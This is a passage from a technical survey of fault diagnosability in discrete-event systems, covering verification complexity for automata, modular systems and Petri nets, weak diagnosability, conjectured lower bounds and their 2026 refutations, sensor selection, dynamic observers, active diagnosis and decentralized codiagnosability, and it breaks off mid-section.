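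The limit of 2n² counts the faulty pairs with both values of the bit. Counting only the marked pairs gives n², the limit in Yoo and Garcia's *Event Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Uniformly and Nonuniformly Bounded Diagnosis Delays*. For the five-state valve, these limits are 50 and 25 events, and the actual delay is 2. Rintanen's tighter limit of (n² − n)/2 counts only observations.

An engineer usually wants to know whether a fault will be detected within a particular delay Δ. To check this, Cassez replaces the left copy's flag with a counter that starts at the fault, then searches for a pair of matching runs in which the counter exceeds Δ. With Δ = 2n², this search also determines whether the system is diagnosable, but it takes time of order n⁴ instead of n². A binary search over Δ finds the exact worst-case delay, which Cassez estimates also takes time of order n⁴. Yoo and Garcia's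 method finds it in time of order n³. Kart's method computes the same delay from the diagnoser, which may be exponentially large.

Counting repeated faults is harder than detecting that one has occurred. Yoo and Garcia give an example of a machine with two hidden modes. Two faults precede each visible event c in the first mode, and one does in the second. After seeing c n times, an observer can be certain only that at least n faults have occurred. If the machine is in the first mode, 2n faults have already occurred, and the observer will not be certain of the last of them until c has occurred n more times. Every fault is eventually counted, but the delay grows without limit, even though the machine is a finite automaton. For plain detection in a finite automaton, the delay is always bounded if every fault is eventually detected.

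Pairs of runs are still enough to check the counting property. Yoo and Garcia label a move of the twin plant +1 or −1 when a fault occurs in only one copy, then use a shortest-path algorithm to check whether the difference between the two fault counts can grow without limit. For n states and m events, this takes time of order n³m² or n⁵, whichever is smaller.

### Systems described by modules

A quadratic-time check is practical for one automaton of moderate size. Most plant models start as separate components, and composing k components of n states each can give nᵏ combined states. The twin plant then has on the order of n²ᵏ state pairs. Ten independent copies of the small valve have nearly ten million combined states and about 95 trillion pairs.

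No general method avoids this growth unless the widely held belief that P ≠ PSPACE is wrong. *P* is the class of problems that a program can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input, and *PSPACE* is the class it can solve with polynomial memory. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called *PSPACE-complete*. Xiang Yin and Lafortune proved in 2017 that checking diagnosability of a modular system is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time check would imply P = PSPACE. Tomáš Masopust and Yin later showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete even if every event the modules share is observable.

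In *Diagnosability Verification for Automata and Petri Nets*, Miao, Jančar and colleagues restate the construction behind the 2017 proof. It starts from a known PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether k automata all accept some common word. Each automaton is given a fault event that can occur only in its accepting states, and an observable event τ that can occur in any state without changing it. The automata share the fault event, so it can occur only when they are all in accepting states at once, having read a word that they all accept.

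If such a word exists, the fault can occur after it and be followed by τ forever. A normal run can also read that word and then produce τ forever, so the fault is not diagnosable. If no such word exists, the fault can never occur, and the system is trivially diagnosable. Checking a modular system for diagnosability is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether its modules can reach a given combination of states.

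The two standard assumptions also become harder to check. For a single automaton, a program can test in linear time whether the system ever halts and find hidden loops with a standard graph search. For a modular system, Miao and colleagues prove that both tests are PSPACE-complete.

### Petri nets

A *Petri net* describes a system using *places* that hold tokens and *transitions* that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. The distribution of tokens is the system's state. A net is *bounded* if no place can hold more than a fixed number of tokens. A bounded net has finitely many states, so the methods for automata apply to it. An unbounded net, such as a model of a queue with no maximum length, can have infinitely many states.

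*A New Approach for Diagnosability Analysis of Petri Nets Using Verifier Nets* (Cabasino, Giua and colleagues, 2012) extends the twin plant to both kinds. Its *verifier net* joins the full net to a copy without fault transitions, and the two fire together whenever they produce the same observable label. For a bounded net, the test builds the graph of all reachable states and looks for a loop after a fault. As stated, the test counts any loop, including one in which only the normal copy moves, so it would reject a Petri net version of the clicking valve. Cabasino and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not in general keep the graph from becoming very large.

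For an unbounded net, the check uses a finite summary called the *coverability graph*, in which ω stands for a number of tokens that can grow without limit. This graph can contain loops that the net cannot repeat forever. In the paper's main example, each event *a* adds a token to a store. At some point the net makes a hidden choice between a fault and a harmless event, and *a* stops. On either branch, each event *b* removes one token from the store. The faulty branch can also produce *d*, and the normal branch can produce *c*.

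Suppose *a* occurs k times before the fault. The faulty branch can then produce *b*, as the normal branch does, at most k times before it must produce *d*, so every fault is detected within k + 1 events. Because k is unbounded, the delay is too, and the net is diagnosable without a uniform bound. Unlike a finite automaton, the net prevents the faulty branch from producing *b* forever by running out of tokens.

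The coverability graph of the verifier net still has a loop on *b* after the fault, because ω minus one is ω. To rule it out, Cabasino and colleagues compute C·y, the change in tokens after one pass through the loop, where y counts how often each transition fires and C is the matrix of token changes. The loop can repeat forever only if C·y has no negative entry. Each *b* removes a token, so this loop fails the condition.

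Deciding diagnosability for unbounded nets is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the net. Checking the liveness assumption on which diagnosability depends, that the net cannot halt, is harder still in the worst case. Miao and colleagues cite results showing that this problem is Ackermann-complete, which means that the computation required can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

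### Weak diagnosability

Ordinary diagnosability requires every continuation of a faulty run to reveal the fault. *Weak diagnosability* requires only that some continuation does. In the notation of the original definition, a system is weakly diagnosable if

(∀ faulty s ∈ L) (∃t ∈ L/s) (∀ω ∈ L) [ P(ω) = P(st) ⇒ ω contains a fault ]

For example, a jam in the valve that can idle forever is not diagnosable even with a flow sensor, but it is weakly diagnosable, because *open, close* is always a possible continuation and would prove the jam. Without the sensor, the jam is not even weakly diagnosable, because a healthy valve can produce any observations that a jammed one can.

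Weak diagnosability takes more computation to check than ordinary diagnosability. Ordinary diagnosability is disproved by a single faulty run that matches a normal run. Disproving weak diagnosability requires a faulty run for which every continuation has a matching normal run. Different continuations may match different normal runs, so a pair of states cannot represent all the matches at once.

Miao and colleagues' algorithm therefore tracks the system's state together with the set of states that a normal run with the same record could have reached. When the set is empty, no normal run fits the record and the fault is certain. The system is weakly diagnosable if, from every faulty situation it can reach, some continuation empties the set. For the idling valve with a flow sensor, the set is {0} when the jammed valve is in state 3. It becomes {1} after *open* and empty after *close*. Without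 the sensor, the set alternates between {0} and {1, 2} and never empties.

A system with n states has 2ⁿ such sets, and the algorithm takes time of order 2ⁿ multiplied by a polynomial. An earlier algorithm, from 2021, had a factor of 2⁴ⁿ instead. For six states, 2ⁿ is 64 and 2⁴ⁿ is nearly 17 million.

For Petri nets, Miao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide weak diagnosability in every case. They encode a simple program with two counters as a net. A net cannot test whether a place is empty, so it can take the program's "counter is zero" branch when the counter is not zero. For each of these wrong moves, the construction adds a second transition with the same label, which leads to a copy of the program that ends in a harmless event instead of a fault. A normal run can therefore produce the same labels as any faulty run that made a wrong move, but not the same labels as one that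 followed the program correctly to its end. The net is weakly diagnosable exactly when the program halts for some starting values of its counters, and no algorithm can decide that in general.

The table gives the best general running times, leaving out smaller factors, and the complexity class of each problem. *NL* is the class of problems that a nondeterministic program can solve in logarithmic memory. Diagnosability of one automaton is in NL because the search needs to store little more than the current pair of states.

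| System | Diagnosability | Weak diagnosability |
|---|---|---|
| One automaton with n states | n²; NL-complete | 2ⁿ; PSPACE-complete |
| k modules with up to n states each | n²ᵏ; PSPACE-complete | 2 to the power nᵏ; EXPSPACE-complete |
| Petri net, possibly unbounded | EXPSPACE-complete | undecidable |

### Could faster algorithms exist?

Complexity theorists have no general way to prove that an algorithm is the fastest possible, so they usually show that a faster one would disprove a conjecture that has withstood attempts to refute it. In March 2026, Miao and colleagues argued in this way that several of the known diagnosability checks are optimal, but seven months later two of the conjectures they had used turned out to be false.

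Their argument for one automaton uses the *orthogonal-vectors problem*. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps. According to the orthogonal-vectors conjecture, no algorithm solves the problem in time n^(2−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, even if the vectors have only a constant times log n entries.

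Miao and colleagues turn the two lists into a single automaton. For each u, it has a branch that outputs the digits of u, undergoes a hidden fault, and then outputs any digits. For each v, it has a normal branch that outputs 0 wherever v has a 1 and either digit wherever v has a 0, and then outputs any digits. This normal branch can therefore begin with exactly the words orthogonal to v.

If u = 101, the faulty branch outputs 101. If v = 010, the normal branch must output 0 in the second position and can output either bit in the other two. It can therefore output 101 as well, and then nothing distinguishes it from the faulty branch. If v = 110, the normal branch must start with 00, so it cannot output 101. The automaton is diagnosable exactly when the lists contain no orthogonal pair. Its size is proportional to n times the length of the vectors, so a diagnosability check that ran in substantially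 less than quadratic time would also solve the orthogonal-vectors problem in substantially less than quadratic time.

For k modules, the argument depends on a conjecture that no algorithm can solve the automata-intersection problem from the 2017 proof in time n^o(k). If the conjecture is true, the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of modules. That would not show that n²ᵏ is optimal, and Miao and colleagues leave open whether the constant 2 in the exponent can be reduced.

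The lower bounds for weak diagnosability depend on two hypotheses about satisfiability. The *3-SAT* problem asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Under the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH), solving this problem takes at least time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. Under the strong version (SETH), the time required approaches 2ⁿ as the conditions are allowed to involve more variables. If ETH is true, no algorithm can check weak diagnosability in time 2^(o(n)). If SETH is true, none can do it in time 2^(n/c) for any c > 2. Even the SETH result does not rule out an algorithm that takes time 2^(n/2), far less than 2ⁿ, so it does not show that the new algorithm is optimal.

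OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's algorithm, which handles conditions of any fixed length in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), apart from a polynomial factor. That exponent grows more slowly than n, so ETH is false, and so is SETH, which implies ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the company's own algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

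Both lower bounds for weak diagnosability have therefore lost their support. This doesn't produce a faster check, because the reductions only show how to solve satisfiability with a fast check for weak diagnosability, not the reverse. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm does not even speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Weak diagnosability is still PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time check remains very unlikely, but an algorithm much faster than 2ⁿ is now an open possibility. The new satisfiability algorithms also have no immediate practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

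The quadratic bound for a single automaton rests on the orthogonal-vectors conjecture. SETH implies this conjecture, but the conjecture does not imply SETH, so it can be true although SETH is false. However, SETH was one of the main reasons for believing it. The remaining evidence is that nobody has found a faster algorithm, and two similar conjectures with that kind of support failed in the same month. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted long-standing beliefs about how fast algorithms can find three numbers that sum to zero and shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier that called both beliefs widely held and gave as the main evidence that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms.

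Williams does not list the orthogonal-vectors conjecture or the automata-intersection conjecture as refuted. Miao and colleagues support the intersection conjecture by citing work on what a faster algorithm would imply for open problems in circuit complexity, so their bound for modular systems does not depend on ETH or SETH alone.

Even if the quadratic bound fails, the speedup may be too small for engineers to notice. Williams's algorithm for three numbers reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. With the same reduction, a diagnosability check on a system with a million states would run about 1 per cent faster, before counting the overhead of a more complicated algorithm.

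## Which sensors are needed, and can control actions replace them?

The checks described so far assume a fixed set of sensors. An engineer who is still designing the machine can run the same checks on different sets to find the cheapest one that makes the system diagnosable. Each event σ that a sensor could report has a cost c(σ), and the engineer minimizes the total cost of the observable events. If no affordable set works, the engineer can sometimes change the controller's actions so that faults are diagnosable with the sensors the machine already has.

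### The cheapest sensors for the valve

Suppose that logging the commands of the small valve is free, a flow meter costs 3 and a position switch costs 1. The switch sits on the valve and reports an event, *shift*, when the valve physically opens. The healthy cycle now has four events:

0 –open→ 1 –shift→ 1′ –flow→ 2 –close→ 0

After the valve jams, the *open* and *close* events still alternate. Either sensor reveals the jam at the next *close*, two events after it happens, so the switch is the best choice.

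The answer changes if the pipe can also clog. The valve then opens normally but no water flows, so the switch shows nothing unusual. The flow meter shows that something is wrong, but not whether the valve or the pipe is to blame. If at most one of the two faults can occur in a run, the possible selections compare as follows:

| Sensors | Cost | Detects a jam, if the pipe cannot clog | Detects that one of the two faults has occurred | Detects each fault and tells which it is |
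|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no | no | no |
| position switch | 1 | yes | no | no |
| flow meter | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| both | 4 | yes | yes | yes |

The cheapest selection therefore costs 1, 3 or 4, depending on how specific the diagnosis has to be.

The sensors needed can also depend on how quickly a fault must be detected. In *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers*, Cassez and Tripakis give an example in which a faulty run produces *a*, *b*, *a* and a normal run produces a single *a* or a single *b*. Detecting the fault within two events requires sensors for both *a* and *b*. If detection can take three events, a sensor for *a* is enough, because only the faulty run produces *a* twice.

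Some sensors detect that one of several events occurred but not which one. In another of the paper's examples, a faulty run produces *a* and then *b*, while a normal run produces only *a* or only *b*. A sensor that signals for either event is enough to diagnose the fault, because two signals occur only in a faulty run. A sensor for just one of the events is not enough, because a normal run can also produce that event.

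### A light that showed the command

A position indicator helps only if it measures the valve's actual position. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported later that year that a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the power that opened it. The light went off when the power did, and the operators assumed the valve had shut. It stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, draining coolant the reactor needed.

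The light indicated an event that follows every command to close, whether or not the valve closes, so it added no information to a record of the commands. It therefore could not distinguish any run with a stuck valve from a run with a working one, but a switch on the valve itself could have.

The fault may still have been diagnosable. The light was a poor choice of sensor, but diagnosability depends on the combined readings of all the instruments. The operators had other evidence, including a high temperature in the pipe downstream of the valve, but they discounted it because a small leak had often made that pipe run hot before.

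### Why more sensors never hurt

Adding a sensor cannot make a diagnosable system undiagnosable. Let P be the projection for the original sensors and P⁺ the projection after more are added. Erasing the extra events from P⁺(s) gives P(s), so any two strings that look the same under P⁺ also look the same under P. Adding sensors therefore never introduces new possible explanations for a faulty run. If all the explanations contained a fault before, the remaining ones still do, so the old delay bound still holds. This assumes that the new sensors never fail.

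This property, *monotonicity*, shortens the search for a good set of sensors. If the system is not diagnosable even with all available sensors, no selection will work. Otherwise, the search can skip every subset of a set that fails, because those subsets also fail, and every superset of a set that works, because adding sensors cannot lower the cost.

Because of monotonicity, an engineer can also remove unnecessary sensors quickly. The engineer starts with all the sensors and removes each in turn, putting it back if the system is no longer diagnosable. One pass is enough, because a sensor that is necessary in a larger set is still necessary after others are removed. With 20 sensors, this takes about 20 checks, whereas testing every subset would take about a million. Removing a sensor can create a loop of unobservable events, so the engineer needs a check that allows such loops, like the one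 Cassez and Tripakis published in 2008.

The result is a set from which no sensor can be removed, but it may not be the cheapest set. In the valve example, an engineer who removes the switch first has to keep the flow meter and pays 3 instead of 1. Trying to remove the most expensive sensor first would solve this case but not every case. Suppose two valves sit one after the other on a pipe, and a jam in either could be detected by one flow meter costing 3 or by a switch on each valve costing 2 apiece. An engineer who removes the flow meter first has to keep both switches and pays 4 instead of 3.

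Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003), in *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*, call a selection "optimal" if it cannot be made any coarser, which is the weaker of these two goals. Cassez and Tripakis explain that even finding such a selection is NP-hard for properties in general, but takes polynomial time for monotonic properties such as diagnosability.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

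*NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* (Yoo and Lafortune, 2002) proved that deciding whether a given number of sensors is enough for diagnosability is NP-complete. A twin plant can check any proposed set of sensors in polynomial time. But if a polynomial-time algorithm could always find the smallest set, there would be one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

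Cassez and Tripakis give a shorter proof that uses *cliques*. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. Deciding whether a network contains a clique of *n* points is NP-complete. To turn this into a sensor problem, they make each point an event. For every two unlinked points *a* and *b*, they give the system a branch in which a hidden fault occurs, followed by *a* and *b*. The only normal run produces no events.

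The fault is diagnosable exactly when the observer can see at least one event in every branch. When it is diagnosable, no two events without sensors share a branch, so their points are all linked to one another and form a clique. Finding the smallest set of sensors therefore also finds the largest clique.

Suppose there are four events and the faulty branches are *a b*, *b c* and *c d*. No single sensor covers all three branches, but sensors for *b* and *c* do. The remaining events, *a* and *d*, form a clique because they share no branch. The smallest set of sensors is easy to find with four events, but with hundreds of events and branches, every known exact method can take exponential time.

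Settling for a sensor set that is only close to the smallest may not make the problem much easier. *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control* (2006) studies a related problem, choosing sensors for a supervisor instead of a diagnoser. It concludes that polynomial-time algorithms that find good approximate solutions most likely do not exist. It also shows how to turn the problem into an *integer program*, in which a solver chooses whole-number values that minimise a quantity while satisfying constraints.

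Monotonicity provides such constraints for diagnosability. If a set F fails, every set that works must include at least one sensor outside F. The solver proposes the cheapest set that satisfies the constraints so far, and a twin-plant test checks whether it works. If it fails, the solver adds a new constraint and tries again. The first set to pass is the cheapest possible, because every cheaper set violates a constraint that all working sets satisfy. For the valve and pipe with one combined fault type, the solver first proposes no sensors, which fails. It then proposes the switch alone, which also fails, so any working set must include the flow meter. It next proposes the flow meter alone, which passes.

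The number of rounds can still grow exponentially, but worst cases may be rare in practice. *Sensor selection for detecting deviations from a planned itinerary* (2021) proves that its version of the problem is computationally hard, then uses integer programming to solve instances of realistic size. The sensors in that problem check whether someone keeps to an announced route, so the result is encouraging for fault diagnosis but does not show how well the method works there.

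For automata with clocks, *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) shows that finding the smallest set of sensors is PSPACE-complete. Checking one set needs only polynomial memory, and a program can reuse that memory to check each set in turn. The search therefore takes more time than a single check but stays in PSPACE.

### Switching sensors on and off

A sensor that is on may drain a battery or add traffic to a busy network. A *dynamic observer* reduces this by choosing, after each observation, which sensors to use next.

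Cassez and Tripakis describe a system with two runs, a faulty one that produces *a* then *b* and a normal one that produces *b* then *a*. A fixed set of sensors has to include both to diagnose the fault. A dynamic observer can start with only the sensor for *a* on, then switch to the sensor for *b* once *a* occurs. If *b* follows, the fault is certain. Only one sensor is on at a time, so this uses half as much energy as keeping both on.

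A dynamic observer is an automaton whose states each carry a list of active sensors, and only events that those sensors report can change its state. To check whether a particular observer is enough to diagnose faults, Cassez and Tripakis combine it with the system model, relabel every event that occurs while its sensor is off as unobservable, and apply the usual diagnosability check. The combined model has at most as many states as the product of the system's and observer's state counts, so the check takes polynomial time.

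Finding an observer is harder. For a fixed delay bound k, Cassez and Tripakis treat the search as a game between two players, played on two copies of the system like those in a twin plant:

1. Player 1 chooses which sensors to turn on.
2. Player 2 moves the copies. An event whose sensor is off moves one copy alone. An event whose sensor is on has to occur in both copies at once, and Player 1 then chooses again.
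3. Player 2 wins if one copy gets more than k steps past a fault while the other, with the same record, is still normal. Player 1 wins by preventing this forever.

In the example with two runs, suppose Player 1 starts with the sensor for *a*. Player 2 lets the fault occur in one copy and the hidden *b* in the other, and then both copies produce *a*. Player 1 switches to the sensor for *b*. The faulty copy must produce *b* next, but the normal copy cannot match it, so Player 2 cannot move. If Player 1 starts with the sensor for *b* instead, Player 2 lets the faulty copy produce a hidden *a*, and then both copies produce *b*. The faulty copy has now finished, and the normal one may or may not have produced its *a* yet. Player 1 can no longer rule out the normal run, so Player 2 wins.

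Player 1's choices may depend only on what the active sensors have reported, because a real observer has no other information. Cassez and Tripakis prove that such winning strategies correspond exactly to the dynamic observers that detect every fault within the bound. They also construct a *most permissive observer*, which lists every choice of sensors from which Player 1 can still win, for each record of sensor reports.

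This construction takes time exponential in the number of system states and doubly exponential in the number of sensors, because Player 1 can choose any subset of the sensors at each turn. With s sensors, the doubly exponential factor is 2^(2^s), which is 65,536 for four sensors and about 18 billion billion for six. Cassez and Tripakis suggest using monotonicity here too. If a set of sensors works, so does any set containing it, so the structure needs to list only the minimal sets.

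In *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, Cassez and Tripakis (2010) compare observers by cost, which they define as the long-run average number of active sensors per step on the worst run. They compute a given observer's cost in polynomial time by finding the loop with the highest average. To find the lowest-cost observer, they build a second game from the most permissive observer, in which one player tries to lower the average and the other tries to raise it.

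The valve shows why the delay bound matters for this calculation. Suppose command logs don't count as sensor use and the position switch is the only sensor. The observer can turn the switch on after *open* and off again after *shift*, which keeps it on for one step in four and leaves the delay at two events. If the observer checks only every second cycle, the switch is on for one step in eight and the delay can reach four events. In general, checking every m-th cycle keeps the switch on for 1/(4m) of the steps and gives a delay of up to 2m events. Without a set limit on the delay, no bounded-delay observer would minimize switch use, because checking less often would always reduce it further.

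*A General Approach for Solving Dynamic Sensor Activation Problems* (Yin and Lafortune) extends the most permissive observer to any property that depends only on the set of states consistent with the record. Such properties include diagnosability within K steps, opacity, and the ability to predict faults.

### Placing sensors from the equations

Engineers often have equations for a machine before they have a model of its events. Krysander and Frisk (2008), in *Sensor Placement for Fault Diagnosis*, choose sensors by looking only at which variables appear in which equations. Their main example has five unknown variables, a known input u and four faults:

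e₁: ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₅

e₂: ẋ₂ = −2x₂ + x₃ + x₄

e₃: ẋ₃ = −3x₃ + x₅ + f₁ + f₂

e₄: ẋ₄ = −4x₄ + x₅ + f₃

e₅: ẋ₅ = −5x₅ + u + f₄

where ẋ is the rate of change of x. Five equations are just enough to determine five unknowns, so nothing is left over to check against. A sensor adds an equation without adding an unknown. If it measures x₄, then e₄, e₅ and the sensor's own equation y = x₄ contain only two unknowns, x₄ and x₅. Eliminating both leaves a *residual*, a quantity computed from known signals that is zero when there is no fault:

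ÿ + 9ẏ + 20y − u = ḟ₃ + 5f₃ + f₄

The residual depends on f₃ and f₄, so this sensor makes those two faults detectable. It gives no information about f₁ or f₂, because x₃ does not influence x₄.

In general, a sensor helps detect the faults that can influence the variable it measures. The input affects x₅, which affects x₃ and x₄. Those two affect x₂, which affects x₁. A sensor on x₁ or x₂ therefore makes all four faults detectable, as does a pair of sensors on x₃ and x₄.

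Telling faults apart requires more than detecting them. Krysander and Frisk call a fault *isolable* from another if it is still detectable after the other fault's equation is deleted. With one sensor on x₁, there are six equations and five unknowns. Deleting any of the five original equations leaves five equations for five unknowns, with no redundancy for detecting another fault, so no fault is isolable from another. Two sensors are enough for the best possible isolation, and five pairs achieve it: {x₁, x₃}, {x₁, x₄}, {x₂, x₃}, {x₂, x₄} and {x₃, x₄}. Faults f₁ and f₂ still can't be isolated from each other because they enter the same equation.

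The new sensors can also fail. If the diagnosis must also distinguish their faults from the others, there are nine minimal selections. One of them has two sensors on x₁ and one on x₃, so installing a second sensor on the same variable can be a minimal way to monitor the first.

This method works for large nonlinear models and can be used early in a design, before anyone knows the exact coefficients. However, Krysander and Frisk acknowledge that its results hold only in the best case. Suppose that x₃ and x₄ both equal x₅ and a sensor measures the difference x₃ − x₄. A fault in x₅ changes both terms equally, so the sensor always reads zero, but counting equations makes the fault appear detectable. *Sensor Placement for Fault Isolation in Linear Differential-Algebraic Systems* (Frisk, Krysander and Åslund, 2009) avoids such errors by working with the actual equations, but its method applies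 only to linear models.

### When a sensor fails

The cheapest set of sensors has no redundancy. If the valve has only a position switch and the switch fails, a healthy valve produces the same sequence, *open, close*, as a jammed one. A diagnoser whose model leaves out switch failures will then raise a false alarm. If the model includes them, the diagnoser can never confirm a jam.

Installing both sensors solves this problem as long as at most one of them fails. In each cycle, a healthy valve then produces *shift*, *flow* or both, and a jammed valve produces neither. A jam can still be diagnosed with certainty two events after it happens, but the cost rises from 1 to 4. If the pipe can also clog, two sensors are not enough, because a clogged pipe and a broken flow meter both produce *open, shift, close*.

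Zaytoon and Lafortune describe a general version of this idea. An engineer first finds the sets of observable events that are each enough for diagnosability. Several partial diagnosers then run in parallel, each based on one set and designed for certain combinations of sensor failures. The engineer has to check in advance that, for every combination of failures that might occur, at least one diagnoser always gives the correct diagnosis. If so, the system is robust.

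Some sensors miss events only occasionally. Researchers model this by adding an unobservable copy of each transition whose event the sensor might miss. For the valve with both sensors, the model then contains a run where both sensors miss their event in every cycle, so a healthy valve looks jammed forever. That run may be extremely unlikely, but diagnosability is defined without regard to probability, so the jam is no longer diagnosable. Engineers who use such sensors have to weigh their cost against their performance, as Lin, Yoo and Garcia (2010) do when choosing between configurations in *Sensor Configuration Selection for Discrete-Event Systems under Unreliable Observations*.

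### Control actions that reveal faults

Commands can sometimes replace a sensor. In the pump and valve model described earlier, closing the valve before stopping the pump would reveal a valve that is stuck open. However, the pump has to run briefly against a closed valve.

*Active diagnosis* is a systematic way to find such changes. It uses a supervisor that chooses, after each observable event, which events to forbid next. The supervisor can forbid only *controllable* events, such as commands, not faults. In 1998, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis showed how to compute a supervisor that keeps the system diagnosable. According to Zaytoon and Lafortune, this method removes the runs that pass through indeterminate cycles of the diagnoser. Lin's 1994 framework took a more direct approach, using algorithms to compute a sequence of test commands.

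A supervisor can make the jam diagnosable in the valve that can idle forever. With a flow sensor, the only obstacle to diagnosis is that the controller may *wait* indefinitely instead of trying the valve. If the supervisor forbids more than five *wait* events in a row, at most five can follow a jam before *open* and *close* reveal it, so the delay is at most seven events.

Without a flow sensor or a position switch, no supervisor can detect that a valve has jammed. A healthy valve could produce any record of observations that a jammed one produces, and the supervisor has no other information to distinguish them. Control actions can steer a system towards behaviour that would reveal a fault, but only if such behaviour exists.

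A supervisor should forbid as little as possible, but there may be no least restrictive supervisor that makes a fault diagnosable unless the engineer fixes the delay bound. In the waiting valve example, any finite limit on the number of waits, such as 5, 50 or 500, makes the jam diagnosable. A higher limit is always less restrictive, but removing the limit entirely makes the jam undiagnosable again.

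*Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (December 2025) gives an algorithm that computes the largest diagnosable behaviour a supervisor can enforce for a fixed number of observations. The algorithm takes time of order 2ⁿn² for a system with n states. Active diagnosis is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

The method works best for faults that can occur only near the start of a run, because it counts the N observations from start-up, not from the fault. It requires every faulty run with at least N observations to have only faulty explanations. The small valve can jam in any cycle, and its record always looks healthy just after a jam. The valve therefore fails this requirement for every N, even though two more events always reveal the jam. According to the paper, the requirement is sufficient but not necessary for such systems. A supervisor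 could satisfy it only by stopping the healthy valve before its N-th observation.

The paper's main advance is to compute a separate supervisor for each module of a large plant, using only that module's model. For three modules with ten states each, this takes on the order of 100,000 steps per module. The combined plant can have 1,000 states, for which the same algorithm would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. According to the paper's theorem, the whole plant is diagnosable if the supervised modules do not conflict, meaning they cannot block one another.

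That theorem needs a further condition, because its proof assumes that a long enough run of the whole plant includes many observations from every module. Two independent valves with flow sensors are a counterexample. If the first valve jams and only the second continues to move, the record looks the same as if the first were healthy and idle. The second valve can keep moving forever without revealing the fault, so the combined system is not diagnosable, although each valve is diagnosable on its own. Local supervisors are therefore enough only if something else, such as a shared schedule, ensures that every module keeps moving. The paper also does not settle when separate supervisors would forbid no more actions than a single supervisor for the whole plant.

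Detection may still come too late to prevent damage. Zaytoon and Lafortune describe a stricter property, *safe diagnosability*, which requires the diagnoser to detect a fault before the system can carry out any forbidden sequence from a given list, so that the controller can switch to a different mode in time. Restricting a plant so that faults show sooner also limits the useful work it can do, and Zaytoon and Lafortune wrote in 2013 that much about this trade-off was still not understood.

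## What changes when observations are split between sites or arrive late?

The guarantees so far assume one observer that receives every observation immediately and in the right order. In a network or a large plant, each monitoring site may detect only the events near it, and messages between sites take time. Lafortune and colleagues trace the study of such systems to two lines of work in the late 1990s. Researchers in Rennes wanted to interpret alarms in telecommunication networks, and Raja Sengupta at Berkeley wanted to diagnose the wireless network that let self-driving vehicles travel in platoons.

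Every site can fail to detect a fault that one central observer would detect, depending on what information the sites exchange and how soon they exchange it.

### Codiagnosability

Suppose there are several sites, and site i sees only its own set of observable events. Write Pᵢ for the projection that erases all the others. In the simplest arrangement, the sites do not communicate at all. Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis (2000) studied this as one of three protocols, and Qiu and Kumar (2006), in *Decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems*, formalized the property it requires as *codiagnosability*. At least one site must detect each fault from its own observations, within a bounded delay:

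(∃n ∈ ℕ) (∀ faulty s ∈ L) (∀t ∈ L/s) [ ‖t‖ ≥ n ⇒ (∃i) Dᵢ ]

where the condition Dᵢ is

every string ω in L with Pᵢ(ω) = Pᵢ(st) contains a fault.

The choice of site comes last in the formula, so different sites may detect different faults. Suppose two valves take turns to run a cycle, and each has a site that sees only that valve's commands and flow. Each site can detect jams in its own valve but not in the other, which is enough to make the plant codiagnosable. If one site's monitor breaks down, jams in its valve go undetected. Basilio and Lafortune therefore defined a stricter property in 2009, *robust codiagnosability*, which allows for the failure of local diagnosers.

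Each site runs an ordinary diagnoser built for its own projection. If the model is correct, diagnosers do not raise false alarms, so one site's alarm is enough to declare a fault without a vote among the sites.

Suppose two sites monitor one small valve. One logs the commands *open* and *close*, and the other records only *flow*. The valve completes k healthy cycles and then jams. The command site's log looks the same as it would for a healthy valve, as it did for the earlier observer without a flow sensor. The flow site has recorded *flow* k times and now records nothing. Without a clock, it can never distinguish the jammed valve from a healthy one that has finished k cycles and not yet started the next.

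Neither site can ever detect the jam with certainty, because each site's record also fits a healthy run. The command site's record fits a run in which water flowed in every cycle, and the flow site's record fits one in which the controller stopped after k cycles. No single healthy run fits both records, so an observer with both sets of events would detect the jam in two events.

### One normal copy for each site

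The twin plant extends to several sites in the same way. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) shows that no site can detect a fault if some faulty run has, for each site, a normal run that looks the same to that site. The check runs one faulty copy of the system alongside one normal copy per site. The normal copy for site i must match the faulty copy only on the events that site i observes. The system fails the test if the copies can reach a loop in which the faulty copy has already failed and keeps taking transitions.

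For the split valve, each triple gives the state of the faulty copy, then the command site's normal copy, then the flow site's:

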